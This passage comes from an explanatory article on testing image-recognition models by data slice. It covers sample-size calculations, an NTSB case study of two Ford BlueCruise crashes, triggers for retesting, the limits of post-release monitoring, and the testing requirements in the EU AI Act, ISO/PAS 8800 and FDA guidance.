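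The record of candidates should list every architecture and combination of settings the developer tried, their scores on each slice, and the rule used to pick the winner. A reviewer can use the length of the list to judge how much luck may have raised the winner's validation score. The record may also show that a weakness was avoidable. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that two optimizers gave nearly equal accuracy on Facet but very different gaps between men and women. A reviewer who saw only the model with the larger gap wouldn't know that the other optimizer had produced a smaller one.

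The developer must keep the final test set out of the search, and each use makes it less trustworthy. Suppose a model whose error rate on a slice is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten equally poor versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the developer has tested on this set.

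### How many images a slice needs

Suppose the limit for a slice is an error rate of 1%. If the true rate were 1% and the images were independent, a model would get through n images without an error with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. The developer needs enough images to bring this down to 5%:

$$0.99^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, it must classify 299 images without an error. For other limits, the number of images is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 5% takes 59 images and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

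This test uses the fewest images, but it rejects many good models. The developer can allow a few errors by using a larger sample. Passing any of the three tests in the table gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

| Errors allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
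| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The difference matters more when a model has to pass on many slices. A model with an error rate of 0.1% on each of 20 slices has a tenth of the allowed rate, but it would pass all 20 zero-error tests only about 0.25% of the time. With 773 images per slice and three errors allowed, it would pass them all about 85% of the time. These tests don't need the stricter thresholds used when searching through many slices, because a model that exceeds the allowed error rate on even one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

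Frames from the same video are not independent, which is easy to overlook. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian are close to a single observation, because a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will often miss them in the next. The developer should count pedestrians instead of frames.

Rare slices require the most images to test if images are collected at random. If a slice makes up one image in a thousand, a random collection of 299,000 images will contain 299 from the slice on average, but it will fall short about half the time. Being 95% sure of getting 299 takes about 328,000 images. The developer therefore has to seek out these cases, for example by filming on unlit roads, staging scenes on a test track or searching old recordings. The search shouldn't rely on the detector under test, because it would leave out the pedestrians that the detector misses. The images should also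 come from many places, since 299 pictures of one street show little about other streets.

### Two crashes into stationary cars

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars on highways at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Fords were traveling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, and their data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

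In January 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had described a relevant limitation in Ford's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Ford had designed it not to respond to reported stationary objects when the car approached at 62 mph or more, because false detections were a risk at long distances. Poor lighting could limit the system further. To Vima's *Hands free driving systems confuse drivers but carmakers push for more* (2026) reports that NHTSA thought limits in detecting stationary vehicles at night and at highway speeds appeared to be factors.

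A track test could have exposed this weakness. Testers would place a dummy car in the lane, approach it at 40 to 80 mph by day and by night, and record when the Ford braked. In some runs, a car in front would swerve away at the last moment, as one did before each crash. The test would have to measure the whole vehicle, because the Ford also had separate collision avoidance systems. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and darkness was likely beyond those systems' capabilities, so the Ford would probably have failed the fast night runs.

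An average over all driving would hardly show the problem. Ford said it had safely enabled more than half a billion miles, but presumably very few of them involved a stationary car in the lane. Ford's engineers already knew about the 62 mph cutoff, since they had chosen it. A required minimum score for stationary cars at speeds above the cutoff would have made them either improve the response or justify allowing hands-free driving at those speeds.

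The investigation also found that the driver-monitoring camera system couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without getting an alert. The NTSB examined the system with a test driver holding a phone upright. Ford could have run the same test before release.

The NTSB attributed the crashes partly to the drivers, citing distraction and overreliance on automation in San Antonio, and impairment, disengagement and speeding in Philadelphia. It also criticized Ford's design, partly because drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking. The NTSB's summary of findings doesn't list training data or a broken sensor as a cause. The 62 mph cutoff was also a design choice, but it governed how the car used its detections. The case is therefore good evidence for testing by slice,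 but it doesn't show that a network's architecture or hyperparameters caused a crash.

### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to one version of a model, with one camera and one way of preparing the images. Four common changes can create a weakness that the original test didn't find:

| Change | Why it matters | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | Padding that was even can become uneven | Objects at many positions, especially small ones |
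| Camera | Models that agree on familiar cameras can differ on a new one | Every slice, with images from the new camera |
| Compression | Some classes and groups lose more accuracy than others | Every slice, on the compressed model |
| Retraining | A new seed or new data can move errors to other slices | Every slice, on images not used to choose the new model |

When a change should barely affect the outputs, such as storing weights in 16 bits, the developer can save labelling by running the old and new versions on the same unlabelled images and having people check only those on which the versions disagree. If the versions agree on all of 299 images chosen at random from a slice, they disagree on fewer than 1% of the slice's images, at 95% confidence.

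Developers can also agree on the tests with a regulator in advance. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers this for AI in medical devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once a plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission.

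### What monitoring can and cannot catch

Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that the test plan left out, such as a new type of vehicle or a lens that gets dirty in winter. It works best when the right answer eventually becomes known, as when a biopsy shows whether a skin cancer classifier was correct.

Missed objects are much harder to catch. A detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no record of one, so the developer may never learn of the error unless a driver, another sensor or a crash reveals it. Checking a random sample of images helps little with rare slices. If a detector fails on 5% of a slice that makes up 0.1% of images, a check of 10,000 images will find an average of 0.5 failures in that slice.

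The NTSB found that Ford's data collection programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers could be slow to learn of crashes involving partial automation. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, so NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving the Ford vehicles it reviewed. The NTSB has recommended requiring crash data recording and automatic crash notification. These measures would help investigators find a weakness sooner, but only after it had caused a crash.

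### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, protect it against adversarial attacks. The article sets no minimum score and doesn't mention subgroups, architecture or hyperparameters. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

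Annex IV of the Act goes further by requiring the technical documentation for high-risk systems to cover the key design choices, the reasons for them, and accuracy for specific groups of people. It doesn't explicitly require a record of rejected candidates.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including some biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Article 15 won't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because separate vehicle legislation covers cars. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to that legislation.

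Testing a model on subgroups may require sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity. The amendment also lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would be effective. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but it could leave a developer without the labels needed to retest a later version.

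The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for two kinds of road vehicle hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, for example because the system misjudges its surroundings. A systematic weakness usually belongs under ISO 21448, since the network runs as its developers built it. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It has a chapter on selecting AI technologies and architectural measures, and also covers performance thresholds and retesting after retraining.

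ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for each project. ISO also says the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A reviewer can use the document to ask why a carmaker chose an architecture, but the two still have to agree on minimum scores for tasks such as detecting small pedestrians at night.

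The most detailed recommendations come from the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers set performance criteria in advance and report performance, with confidence intervals, for subgroups such as age, sex, disease severity and equipment type. They should keep the test data from developers and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should also explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they release.

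The FDA also asks for the architecture, the optimization method, the training hyperparameters and any results from tuning. The description should be detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. But in its list for model development, the FDA doesn't ask for the rejected candidates, the number of seeds or the rule used to choose the winner. A manufacturer could probably follow the draft without revealing that it had trained 300 networks and kept the one with the best average. The recommendations are nonbinding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalizing them a top priority for fiscal 2027.
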